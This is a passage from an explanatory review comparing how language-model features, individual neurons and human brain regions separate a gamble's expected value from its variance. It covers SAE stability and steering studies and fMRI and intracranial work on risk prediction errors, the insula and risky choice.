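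Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the model's activity and predict the next token. Unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true structure, different SAEs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features.

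In the toy system, any two different directions in the plane are enough to rebuild h. If E and V usually occur together, one SAE might learn a feature for each, while another learns two mixtures of them. Both would capture the plane, but only the first would appear to separate value from variance. A feature that looks like variance is therefore stronger evidence if it reappears in SAEs trained from other seeds.

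A feature with a convincing label may not reflect anything the model learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for testing many voxels at once. Méloux and colleagues note that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained network still turns different words into different vectors, so a feature can respond to the word "risk" without any learning. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of a result comes from the text and the method alone.

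Comparing SAE features with a plain probe is also useful, because the probe uses the whole activity vector, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. If a probe predicts variance much better than the best SAE feature does, that feature isn't the model's full representation of variance.

### What steering SAE features shows

Steering provides the most direct evidence on double dissociation, but that evidence is mixed. On AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, SAE features performed worse than simple baselines, with plain prompting well ahead. *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) argues that this was partly because the features and labels were poorly chosen. It used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, with users' tags as labels. Each SAE feature served as a probe that predicted a tag if the feature was active on enough of the post's tokens. After removing rare tags,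 and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, the method kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

The experiment then steered Gemma-2-9B-IT with these features, and another language model rated the answers for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the topic. The features performed almost as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but worse than prompting. The chosen features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels from Neuronpedia, the database that Chen and colleagues used. Surprisingly, removing the filter for likely effects on the output made little difference. Features that detected one of these topics well also tended to make the model write about it.

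This is good evidence that the features affect their own topic. General damage to the model's output also lowers the ratings for fluency and following instructions, but those ratings don't show whether steering one variable leaves a closely related one unchanged. It is also easier to judge whether a model is writing about baseball than whether its estimate of a gamble's variance has changed.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) directly measured the side effects of steering 300 features in each of four models, from the small Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B. Duan measured how consistently each feature pushed the output in one direction across different texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how many features in a later layer also changed.

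Duan then used each feature's properties to predict which features would have the cleanest effects when steered. In GPT-2-small, features whose decoder directions lay close to many others disturbed more features downstream, as expected when directions overlap. In Llama, the features predicted to be cleanest caused about a quarter less disturbance for the same effect than those predicted to be least clean. Their consistency was still only 0.22, compared with 0.88 for the best group in Pythia, so the same feature could affect a large model's output quite differently in different contexts.

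Duan used a steering strength of 1, while *Steering LLMs?* tried strengths from 100 to 575 in a different model, so neither result predicts the other. Steering a risk feature should probably change later features for caution, so a change in a later feature isn't always an unwanted side effect. Testing for double dissociation would require naming a second variable, such as expected value, and checking that it stays the same. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model, which suggests checking those connections as well as the text that activates the feature.

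### Individual neurons as an alternative

Some researchers now think they can study a model's own neurons instead of training an SAE. Most layers of a language model contain a feed-forward network, or MLP, with thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers had largely stopped studying individual neurons because a single one often responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

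Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as SAE features do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Responses that seem unrelated often turn out to be extensions of one job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

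Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John". Similarly, a neuron that responds to both lotteries and house fires might have the single effect of making cautious words more likely, and a label based on those texts could miss that effect.

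In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods did. A neuron can therefore be a good way to change a behaviour without being the best way to detect the related concept.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to only a few of its many "expert" networks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one. Written descriptions of the neurons were enough to distinguish passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy.

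inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that this sparsity looks different as models grow. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error, the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%). But it needed about 286,000 neurons for each token, compared with about 14,000. A model may therefore have individually understandable neurons and still spread a calculation over far more of them than anyone can easily follow. The study didn't test the 90% estimate.

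Features can overlap in the residual stream even if each MLP neuron represents only one. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into almost perpendicular directions in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not in MLP neurons. Most probes and steering vectors for risk act on the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, one neuron might write only variance and another only expected value, but a probe reading their combined output would still have to separate overlapping directions.

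## How the brain tracks the spread of outcomes

Preuschoff, Bossaerts and Quartz designed a card game in which expected value and variance don't rise and fall together. They published their first results from it in 2006, in *Neural Differentiation of Expected Reward and Risk in Human Subcortical Structures*. Other researchers have since used the game in studies with electrodes inside the skull.

### The card game

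The deck has ten cards, numbered 1 to 10. The player bets $1 that the second card will be higher than the first, or that it will be lower. The first card appears, and about seven seconds later the second card settles the bet. A correct guess wins $1 and a wrong guess loses $1. The first card doesn't go back into the deck, so if it shows the number C and the player bet on "higher", 10 − C of the nine remaining cards will win:

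p = (10 − C) / 9

A first card of 2 gives p = 8/9, and a first card of 10 means certain defeat. Over the ten possible first cards, p takes ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. With stakes of ±1, the formulas for expected value and variance become:

expected value = p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

variance = 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

As the probability of winning, p, rises from 0 to 1, expected value rises linearly from −1 to 1. Variance is zero at both ends, where the outcome is certain, and would peak at 1 if p were 0.5. A bet with p = 1/9 has the same variance (0.40) as one with p = 8/9, but their expected values are −0.78 and +0.78. Every p is matched with 1 − p in this way, so expected value and variance are uncorrelated across the game.

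These pairs also separate variance from hazard, because the chance of losing is much higher at 1/9 than at 8/9.

Players make no decisions after placing the bet, and they have nothing to learn because the deck is reshuffled every round. Any brain signal between the two cards therefore concerns how the brain assesses a gamble, not how it chooses one.

### An early signal and a late one

Preuschoff's doctoral thesis, *Neural Representations of Expected Reward and Risk during Gambling* (2007), describes the experiment in detail. Nineteen people each played 90 rounds in an fMRI scanner. Preuschoff divided the wait between the cards into the first second and the remaining six, and looked in each part for activity that varied with p either linearly, as expected value does, or in an inverted U, as variance does.

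The signal for expected value appeared in the first second, mainly in the putamen (a large region of the striatum) and the ventral striatum. The signal for variance appeared mostly later in the wait, in the ventral striatum and an area behind it, parts of the midbrain and thalamus, and the anterior insula on both sides.

In the striatum, a straight line explained 66% to 87% of the differences in average activity between the ten probabilities. For the late signal, an inverted U explained 80% to 89% in the four regions tested. These figures overstate the fit, because Preuschoff chose the regions because they showed these patterns. A better check used the period before the first card, when every bet has an even chance of winning and variance is at its highest. Activity in the late-signal regions was then about as strong as it was for intermediate probabilities after the first card.

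Activity in one part of the left ventral striatum first followed expected value and then, from about four seconds after the first card, followed variance. Preuschoff concluded that the brain separates the two quantities in both space and time. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* shows a similar sequence in single dopamine neurons, with a brief response to the predicted reward and then more sustained activity related to risk. Timing is less precise in the scanner than in single-neuron recordings because the blood response is slow. The wait between the two cards also hardly varied, so the variance signal could either begin a fixed time after the first card or build up towards the second.

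Variance is not the only quantity that peaks at even odds. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is, does so too:

entropy = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

At p = 8/9, entropy is 50% of its maximum and variance is 40%, a difference that would be hard to detect in a brain scan. Doubling the stakes would distinguish the two, because it quadruples variance and leaves entropy unchanged, but the stakes in the card game were always $1. Preuschoff favoured variance because the sustained activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys also depends on the size of the reward.

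### Does the brain need variance to value a gamble?

In finance theory, a gamble's value depends on its expected value and variance. Other economic theories don't use variance. In expected utility theory, people convert each payoff x into a utility u(x) and average the utilities. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, people use a function v to value payoffs as gains or losses, and replace each probability p with a weight w(p) that typically overstates small chances and understates large ones. All three theories can account for risk-averse choices, so such choices don't show that the brain computes variance.

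For the card game, the theories give these values, where ρ is the player's attitude to variance:

| Theory | Value of the bet | As p rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p · u(1) + (1 − p) · u(−1) | Rises in a straight line |
| Mean and variance | (2p − 1) + ρ · 4p(1 − p) | Rises in a curve, unless ρ is extreme |
| Prospect theory | w(p) · v(1) + w(1 − p) · v(−1) | Rises, most steeply near 0 and 1 |

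The early signal in the striatum fits expected utility as well as it fits expected value, because both rise in a straight line with the probability of winning when there are only two possible payoffs. With ten noisy averages, it would also be hard to rule out the slight curve that prospect theory predicts. The late signal is more informative because it falls again above p = 0.5. In every theory, a better chance of winning makes the bet more valuable, so this signal can't represent the bet's value. It is good evidence that the brain estimates uncertainty in some form.

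The brain need not use its estimate of variance to make choices. Someone could choose as prospect theory describes and still track variance for another purpose, such as deciding how much to learn from an outcome. Preuschoff's thesis also analyzes, in work with Bruguier and Bossaerts, how the signals for expected value and variance combine. The combination that best fitted activity in the striatum and insula added variance to expected value, whereas a risk-averse investor would subtract it. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex followed changes in this sum, which the thesis interprets as a measure of conflict or attention rather than of value.

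Studies of choice don't settle the dispute either. In Symmonds and colleagues' study, volunteers' choices fitted a formula with mean, variance and skewness, which favours the finance approach over prospect theory. But in Wright and colleagues' study, volunteers took negatively skewed lotteries twice as often as positively skewed ones, which a formula with only mean and variance can't explain. This result is also hard to explain with prospect theory, because people who give too much weight to a small chance of a large win should find positive skewness attractive.

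### Errors in predicting risk

A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. Variance is the average square of this error, so it tells a player how large a surprise to expect. The risk prediction error compares the surprise that actually occurred with that average:

risk prediction error = (outcome − expected value)² − variance

A bet with p = 8/9 has an expected value of 0.78 and a variance of 0.40. If the player wins, the squared error is (1 − 0.78)², or about 0.05, and the risk prediction error is −0.35, which is negative because the win was less surprising than the average outcome. If the player loses, the squared error is (−1 − 0.78)², or about 3.16, and the risk prediction error is +2.77. Wins are eight times as common as losses, so the risk prediction errors average zero. If they averaged more than zero over many bets, the player would have been underestimating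 the risk.

| Chance of winning | Outcome | Reward prediction error | Risk prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/9 | Win | +0.22 | −0.35 |
| 8/9 | Loss | −1.78 | +2.77 |
| 1/9 | Win | +1.78 | +2.77 |
| 1/9 | Loss | −0.22 | −0.35 |

An unlikely win and an unlikely loss have opposite reward prediction errors but the same risk prediction error. Across the whole game, the two kinds of error are uncorrelated.

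In a 2008 study that is also a chapter of the thesis, Preuschoff, Quartz and Bossaerts looked for risk prediction errors in the scans of the same 19 people. They expected to find these errors in the insula, which earlier experiments had linked to several kinds of uncertainty. Activity in the anterior insula on both sides of the brain rose with the risk prediction error soon after each card. A separate signal for variance peaked just before the second card, in a slightly higher and more forward part of the insula.

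The first card produces a risk prediction error because it changes the expected value, which is zero when the player bets. The average squared change is 0.41, so the error is calculated by squaring the new expected value and then subtracting 0.41. It is largest, at +0.59, when the card settles the bet. The early insula signal was therefore strongest when no uncertainty remained, and the later one when the odds were close to even. In a study that averaged activity over the whole wait, the two signals could have partly cancelled out.

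Responses to the first card can't show whether the early signal is a risk prediction error. The formula subtracts the same variance, 0.41, from every squared change, which doesn't alter their order, so a signal for how much the card changed the odds would look the same. The second card is a better test because the variance subtracted then differs from round to round.

### Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex

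The orbitofrontal cortex lies on the underside of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes. In *The neural dynamics of reward value and risk coding*, Li, Vanni-Mercier and colleagues analysed recordings from electrodes there in six patients with epilepsy. The patients watched slot machines that paid €20 with a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and had 20 spins to work out how likely each machine was to pay. About 400 milliseconds after a machine appeared, the electrical response grew with the probability of reward. Another signal, strongest when that probability was 0.5, emerged late in the wait for the result and continued once the result was known.

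This is the same order as in the card game, at a much finer time scale. But Li and colleagues averaged the risk signal from the electrode contact where it was strongest in each patient, and measured it in the period when it peaked. Both choices make a signal look larger and clearer than it would in a fresh sample.

In *Temporally organized representations of reward and risk in the human brain*, Man, Cockburn and colleagues (2024) had ten patients with epilepsy play the card game. They recorded 1,440 rounds from 428 electrode contacts and pooled the contacts as if they all came from one brain. For each region and moment, they trained a decoder to distinguish rounds where a variable was high from rounds where it was low. The decoder's score is the probability that it ranks a random high round above a random low one, so 0.5 is chance.

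| Variable | Region | When decoding succeeded | Peak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 40–142 ms after first card appeared | 0.576 |
| Expected value | Amygdala | 44–102 ms after first card appeared | 0.564 |
| Variance | Orbitofrontal cortex | 287–317 ms after first card disappeared | 0.551 |
| Reward prediction error | Orbitofrontal cortex | 273–327 ms after second card | 0.554 |
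| Reward prediction error | Anterior insula | 277–307 and 339–405 ms after second card | 0.562 and 0.560 |
| Risk prediction error | Orbitofrontal cortex | 206–293 ms after second card | 0.543 |
| Risk prediction error | Anterior insula | 431–499 ms after second card | 0.540 |

The scores are reliably above chance but low. A decoder with a score of 0.55 puts a pair of rounds in the wrong order 45% of the time. Some of the timings are also surprisingly early. Visual information takes about 40 milliseconds to reach the cortex, and Li's patients showed a response to reward probability only after 400 milliseconds.

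In the table, the brain appears to represent expected value before variance partly because of how the analysis was designed. Man and colleagues looked for expected value only after the first card appeared, and for variance only after it disappeared two seconds later. They note that either variable could also be present at other times.

They had expected to decode variance from the anterior insula, where the fMRI study had found it, but couldn't. One explanation they offer is that their contacts lay along the lower part of the region, closer to where the scans had shown risk prediction errors. The signal may also be missing simply because no contact was in the right place.

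### One code for two errors

In their most unusual result, Man and colleagues trained a decoder to recognise reward prediction errors from activity in the anterior insula 200–391 milliseconds after the second card, then used it, without retraining, to predict risk prediction errors from activity at 383–499 milliseconds. The decoder did better than chance. The two errors are uncorrelated in this game, so a correlation between them can't explain the result. Man and colleagues concluded that the insula uses its representation of the reward prediction error to build the risk prediction error, as the formula requires.

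In the orbitofrontal cortex, by contrast, a decoder trained on one type of prediction error, reward or risk, failed on the other, and different parts of the region contributed to decoding each. The risk prediction error also became decodable about 70 milliseconds before the reward prediction error. If the region calculated the risk error from the reward error, the reward error should have appeared first.

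Given these results, the claim that reward and risk have separate circuits is too simple. The orbitofrontal findings support distinct coding, one of the four meanings of "separate" set out earlier, but in the insula the two errors at least partly share a code. The different locations for expected value and variance are weak evidence for separate circuits. Researchers are more likely to find a signal in a region with more contacts, and the study didn't test whether one region represented variance more strongly than another. Nobody disturbed the signals, so a double dissociation remains untested.

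The decoders may also have detected the player's expectations rather than prediction errors. To isolate the reward prediction error, Man and colleagues removed the part of it that correlated with the outcome. But this error is the outcome minus the expected value, so the remaining variation comes from the expected value, with its sign reversed. They similarly removed the part of the risk prediction error that correlated with the squared reward prediction error, so the remaining variation comes from the variance the player expected beforehand.

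Lingering signals from the two predictions could therefore be mistaken for two new errors. This would also make it easier to explain why decoding of the reward prediction error in the cingulate cortex began two milliseconds after the second card appeared, long before the brain could have processed the card. If the same applies to the insula, its shared code links expected value with variance and is weaker evidence of how the brain calculates one error from another.

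### Surprise as people feel it

All these studies calculated risk from the true odds. Bossaerts (2010), in *Risk and risk prediction error signals in anterior insula*, pointed out that risk and risk prediction errors also have subjective versions, which depend on a person's optimism or tolerance for risk.

Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025), in *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, compared the two versions in 41 people. In the scanner, the volunteers saw cues that predicted a drop of liquid with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1. Some liquids were pleasant, such as fruit juice, others were unpleasant, such as salty water, and one was neutral. For each volunteer, the researchers chose pleasant and unpleasant liquids that the person would squeeze a handgrip equally hard to get or to avoid. The volunteers also rated how pleasant they found the cues and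 the outcomes.

Kim and colleagues defined their errors as absolute differences:

objective error = |value of outcome − expected value of cue|

subjective error = |rating of outcome − rating of cue|

They call both of these risk prediction errors, but neither formula subtracts the variance, so both measure something different from the card game's risk prediction error. Suppose a cue gives a 50% chance of juice worth 1. The expected value is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. Whether or not the juice arrives, the absolute error is 0.5, while the card game's risk prediction error is the squared error minus the variance, or 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. When the cue makes the outcome certain, both are zero. By the card game's formula, the objective risk prediction error would therefore be zero on every trial of this experiment.

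When the outcome arrived, the anterior insula responded more if that outcome had been uncertain than if it had been certain. This held for pleasant and unpleasant liquids, whether or not a drop came. Part of the left anterior insula followed subjective errors more closely than objective ones, while the middle of the insula did the reverse. Direct comparisons between the two measures confirmed both differences.

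The objective error is also ambiguous because it equals the standard deviation of the outcomes the cue predicted. Both are 0.5 after an uncertain cue and 0 after a certain one. The mid-insula signal could therefore be an estimate of risk that persisted until the outcome, rather than a response to surprise.

Kim and colleagues also calculated a subjective error for each cue, defined as the distance between its rating and the average rating of all the cues in that block. Activity in the anterior insula followed this measure for cues that predicted unpleasant liquids, but not for those that predicted pleasant ones. They suggest that the region updates its risk predictions more strongly when something bad may happen. A simpler explanation is that people usually rate unpleasant cues below the average, so the more they dislike a cue, the further its rating is from the average. The response may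 then reflect how bad the liquid will be, which is closer to hazard than to the spread of outcomes.

### Risk or salience?

An uncertain gamble also attracts attention and raises arousal. Neuroscientists call an event salient when it stands out as important, whether good or bad, and many of them regard the anterior insula as a centre for detecting such events. On this reading, its activity rises with variance because people pay more attention to uncertain gambles. *Formalizing the Function of Anterior Insula in Rapid Adaptation* (Bossaerts, 2018) describes the region as tracking both risk and surprise. Kim and colleagues go further and define salience mathematically as risk, so under their definition the risk and salience readings cannot be tested against each other.

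The salience and risk prediction error readings lead to different predictions in the card game. After a certain win, surprise and the risk prediction error are both zero. After a win that had a probability of 8/9, surprise is slightly above zero and the risk prediction error is −0.35. A region that signals surprise should therefore respond more to the 8/9 win, and one that signals risk prediction errors should respond more to the certain win. In the 2008 study, insula activity rose linearly with the risk prediction error, except on rounds with a certain outcome. The researchers argued that without risk there is no error to signal. But the two predictions differ most clearly on these rounds, so salience could still explain the insula's response.

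Preuschoff tested for salience by timing players' reports of whether they had won. If close bets were more gripping, players should have responded more slowly or more quickly after them than after one-sided bets, but none of the 19 players did. This is a weak test, because the players pressed the button after the second card, when the tension was over. Preuschoff also showed that the late signal in the striatum, midbrain and thalamus rose gradually towards even odds, instead of switching on whenever the outcome was uncertain, but arousal could rise in the same way.

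Kim and colleagues recorded pupil size, a more direct measure of arousal, in the scanner. When outcomes arrived, the pupils widened with subjective errors only for unpleasant liquids, while the anterior insula followed these errors for both kinds of liquid. At the cues, the pupils responded in both cases, but the insula responded only to unpleasant cues. If the insula simply registered arousal, its responses should have matched the pupils' more closely.

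Man's recordings also count against surprise as the whole explanation. An unlikely win and an equally unlikely loss are equally surprising, so a decoder couldn't have used a pure surprise signal to tell whether a reward prediction error was positive or negative. The insula's response to Wu and colleagues' skewed gambles showed that variance alone isn't enough either. None of these experiments raised arousal while holding variance fixed, for example by playing a startling sound during a bet that was certain to win.

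## Anticipating gain and harm before a choice

Players of the card game waited for an outcome but had no choice left to make. Other experiments measure brain activity before a choice to test whether it predicts what the person will do. Many of them study reward anticipation, the state of waiting for a reward that a person or animal has learned may come.

Anticipation is the state a person is in while waiting for a possible reward, and it ends when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. It differs from expected value, which anyone can calculate for a gamble that nobody will play, and from a reward prediction error, which occurs at the moment new information changes what the person expects.

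### The monetary incentive delay task

Knutson, Adams and colleagues scanned eight volunteers during a game in which they waited briefly before trying to win money or avoid losing it (*Anticipation of Increasing Monetary Reward Selectively Recruits Nucleus Accumbens*, 2001). Each of the 144 trials began with a shape that appeared for a quarter of a second. A circle meant the volunteer could win money, a square meant they could lose it, and a triangle meant nothing was at stake. Lines across the circle or square showed whether the amount was $0.20, $1 or $5. After a delay of 2 to 2.5 seconds, a white square flashed for about a fifth of a second. Pressing a button in time won the money or prevented the loss, and a message then showed the result.

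The researchers adjusted the length of the flash to each person, aiming for a success rate of about 66%. The actual rate was 70% and didn't differ reliably between amounts. For a volunteer who saw the $5 circle, the quantities were:

| Quantity | When it applies | Value for the $5 circle |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error at the cue | When the circle appears | +$3.19 |
| Expected value | From the cue to the result | $3.50 |
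| Anticipation | During the delay | A state of the volunteer, not a sum of money |
| Receipt | At the result | $5 or nothing |
| Prediction error at the result | At the result | +$1.50 or −$3.50 |

The prediction error at the cue is $3.50 minus the average trial result of $0.31 that the volunteer expects before seeing the shape. Because the $0.31 is constant, this error changes exactly as expected value does. The blood response is also too slow to separate the cue from the short wait that follows it. And because the success rate is constant, activity that grows with the amount could reflect the size of the prize instead of its expected value. Knutson, Taylor and colleagues later varied both the size and the probability of the payoffs in *Distributed Neural Representation of Expected Value*.

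The right nucleus accumbens was more active while volunteers waited for a chance to win $5 than when nothing was at stake. It showed no such increase when they might lose $5. The caudate, another part of the striatum, responded to both. The two $5 cues had the same outcome variance (0.7 × 0.3 × 5² = 5.25), so variance can't explain why the accumbens responded differently to them. But their average outcomes differed in size. Volunteers won an average of $3.50 when they could win $5, but lost an average of only $1.50 when they could lose $5, because they avoided most losses.

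People who said the $5 circle made them happier also tended to have a stronger accumbens response (r = 0.74). With only eight people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.95. Knutson and colleagues also note that, in rats, stress can raise dopamine release in the accumbens, and damage there can make it harder to avoid punishment. The region's selective response to rewards may therefore not extend to every species or task.

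### The anticipatory affect account

The anticipatory affect account is a theory of how feelings ("affect") before a choice influence it. According to *Toward an Affective Neuroscience Account of Financial Risk Taking* (Wu, Sacchet and Knutson, 2012), an uncertain prospect raises arousal. A possible gain makes the arousal positive, like excitement, and goes with activity in the nucleus accumbens. A possible loss makes it negative, like anxiety, and goes with activity in the anterior insula. Most gambles offer both, and the balance between them influences whether the person takes the risk.

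Researchers can calculate both kinds of arousal from two ratings, each measured from the person's own average. Valence is how good or bad something feels, and arousal is how stirring it is:

positive arousal = (arousal + valence) / √2

negative arousal = (arousal − valence) / √2

Suppose someone rates a gamble as neutral in valence but 2 points above average in arousal. Positive and negative arousal are then both 1.4, as they might be for a person facing even odds of winning or losing the same amount. If the person also rated the gamble's valence 2 points above average, positive arousal would be 2.8 and negative arousal would be zero.

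A brain region may respond to a gamble without influencing the choice, or it may predict the choice only because it prepares the hand to press a button. *The risk matrix* (Knutson and Huettel, 2015) therefore distinguishes activity that leads to a choice from activity related to seeing the options or making the movement.

Wu, Sacchet and Knutson tested how regions respond to gambles in a meta-analysis of 28 fMRI studies. Their method takes the location of every reported peak, blurs it to allow for error in its position, and looks for places where the peaks overlap more than randomly placed ones would. Higher scores mean more overlap:

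| Comparison | Studies | People | Highest score, ventral striatum | Highest score, anterior insula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low expected value | 21 | 407 | 55.6 | 20.0 |
| High or low variance | 10 | 164 | 13.3 | 14.1 |
| High or low skewness | 4 | 92 | 11.5 | Not significant |

Expected value is clearly linked to the ventral striatum, which contains the accumbens. For variance, the results for the ventral striatum and the insula are nearly equal. This fits the account, since a high-variance gamble could bring either a large gain or a large loss, but it is weak evidence that the insula is the brain's risk region. Also, two of the ten variance studies, both by Preuschoff, used scans of the same 19 people. The skewness comparison combined positive and negative skewness, so it couldn't test the prediction that positive skewness attracts people and negative skewness repels them.

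### Predicting the next choice

Kuhnen and Knutson (2005), in *The Neural Basis of Financial Risk-Taking*, tested whether activity in these regions predicts choices. Nineteen volunteers each completed 20 blocks of ten choices between two stocks and a bond that always paid $1. One stock was good and the other bad, and volunteers had to work out which was which from the results of all three investments, shown after every choice.

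The good stock gained $10 half the time, and paid nothing or lost $10 a quarter of the time each, which gives an expected value of $2.50. The bad stock swapped the chances of gaining and losing, for an expected value of −$2.50. If q is the probability that a given stock is the good one, its expected value is:

2.50 · q − 2.50 · (1 − q) = 5q − 2.50

Stock A's expected payoff is more than the bond's $1 only if q, the probability that A is the good stock, is above 0.7. At the start of a block q is 0.5, so an investor who cares only about expected value buys the bond. Suppose stock A then gains $10 and stock B loses $10. Each result is twice as likely if A is the good stock, so the odds in favour of A become 4 to 1 and q rises to 0.8. Because q is now above 0.7, the investor should buy A.

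Kuhnen and Knutson called it a risk-seeking mistake to buy a stock when the bond was better by this calculation, and a risk-aversion mistake to buy the bond when a stock was better. For someone who dislikes variance, buying the bond in the second case may be a reasonable and deliberate choice.

After buying the bond, people were more likely to switch to a stock when their accumbens activity was higher. After buying a stock, they were more likely to switch to the bond when activity in the anterior insula was higher. Higher accumbens activity also predicted choosing a stock by mistake, and higher insula activity predicted choosing the bond by mistake. But accumbens activity didn't predict whether people who already held a stock would buy one again.

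According to the published figures, a 0.1% rise in the accumbens signal went with a 0.06% rise in the odds of buying a stock, and the same rise in the insula signal went with a 0.08% rise in the odds of buying the bond. Effects that small would be undetectable in 3,800 choices, so 0.06 and 0.08 are probably changes in the logarithm of the odds, which would mean the odds rose by about 6% and 8%.

It is also uncertain whether the accumbens activity comes before the decision. Someone who has already decided to buy a stock may get excited about it, and that excitement may produce the activity. Kuhnen and Knutson argue against this because accumbens activity predicted stock purchases only when the person's previous choice was a bond. But deciding to switch to a stock may be more exciting than deciding to stay with one.

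Knutson, Wimmer and colleagues (2008), in *Nucleus accumbens activation mediates the influence of reward cues*, tried to change anticipation directly. Fifteen heterosexual men took more financial risks when they expected to see erotic pictures, and the rise in accumbens activity partly accounted for the effect. But the researchers did not manipulate the accumbens itself, so expecting the pictures may have increased both accumbens activity and risk taking by separate routes.

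The strongest evidence that these signals predict choices comes from Mortazavi, Wu and colleagues, who analysed four fMRI studies with 230 people in total in *Deconstructing neural predictors of risky choice* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). They found signals that predicted individual choices in one sample, replicated them in a second, and then tested them on people playing a different gambling game. Activity in the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted risky choices, and activity in the anterior insula predicted safe ones. Kuhnen and Knutson had not found that medial prefrontal activity predicted risky choices.

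This is good evidence of transfer, one of the standards for a separate representation. Mortazavi and colleagues also report a "triple dissociation" between the predictors of choice, responses to seeing the options, and activity related to movement. That result is correlational, because the researchers did not manipulate the signals. People whose insula responded more to risky gambles also had less real-life debt, after controlling for demographics, behaviour and self-reports.

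Evidence of early activity comes from electrical recordings as well as the slow blood signal. In *Reward circuit local field potential modulations precede risk taking*, Hughes, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that electrical activity in the reward circuit changed before people took risks.

### Insula activity before risky choices

Several studies contradict the idea that insula activity leads people to avoid risk. In *Human risk taking and metabolic state* (Geysen, Brands and colleagues, 2026), healthy young men chose between a sure €20 and a gamble that paid between €20.50 and €80 with a stated probability. One group made these choices both hungry and fed, and another made them after a sleepless night and after a normal night's sleep. The researchers measured brain activity when the gamble appeared, before the men could respond.

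In the hunger study, which had usable scans from 26 men, the left anterior insula was more active before the men chose the gamble. No region was significantly more active before safe choices in either study.

The design may explain part of the conflict. Participants couldn't lose money on any of the gambles, so they had less to be anxious about. The comparison between risky and safe choices also didn't adjust for how attractive each gamble was. People mostly accept attractive gambles, and the 2012 meta-analysis found that high expected value activates the anterior insula too. Kuhnen and Knutson, by contrast, adjusted for earnings and uncertainty before they looked for predictors of choice.

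Other studies also found little sign of an insula signal for safety. *A History of Methamphetamine Use Disorder in People with HIV* had participants choose between a safe 20 cents and a risky 40 or 80 cents, and found lower insula activity for safe choices than for risky ones across all participants. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* compared monetary gambles with a game in which people pump up a balloon for money until they stop or it bursts. Risky options raised accumbens activity in both tasks, but the increase in insula activity wasn't common to both.

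The insula may respond to arousal or importance in general. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* (Clark and Dagher, 2014) describes a meta-analysis of 206 fMRI studies in which the insula responded to both gains and losses. If insula activity reflects general arousal, it could precede a safe choice in a task with frightening losses and a risky choice in a task with exciting gains.

Studies of people with brain damage can test whether the insula causes people to avoid risk. If it does, patients with a damaged insula should take more risks. Clark and Dagher report that such patients do place higher bets than healthy people, including at unfavourable odds, and that their bets depend less on the odds. But *The effects of insula damage* found that patients made fewer risky choices than healthy adults when the gambles offered gains. The patients were also less sensitive to differences in expected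 value, for both gains and losses.

These findings are consistent with each other if the insula helps people adjust their behaviour to the odds. Someone who pays little attention to the odds will risk too much on bad gambles and too little on good ones, so how much they risk overall depends on the gambles they are offered. Droutman, Bechara and Read (2015), in *Roles of the Different Sub-Regions of the Insular Cortex in Various Phases*, similarly describe the insula as important for adjusting to risk.

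### Connections to the accumbens

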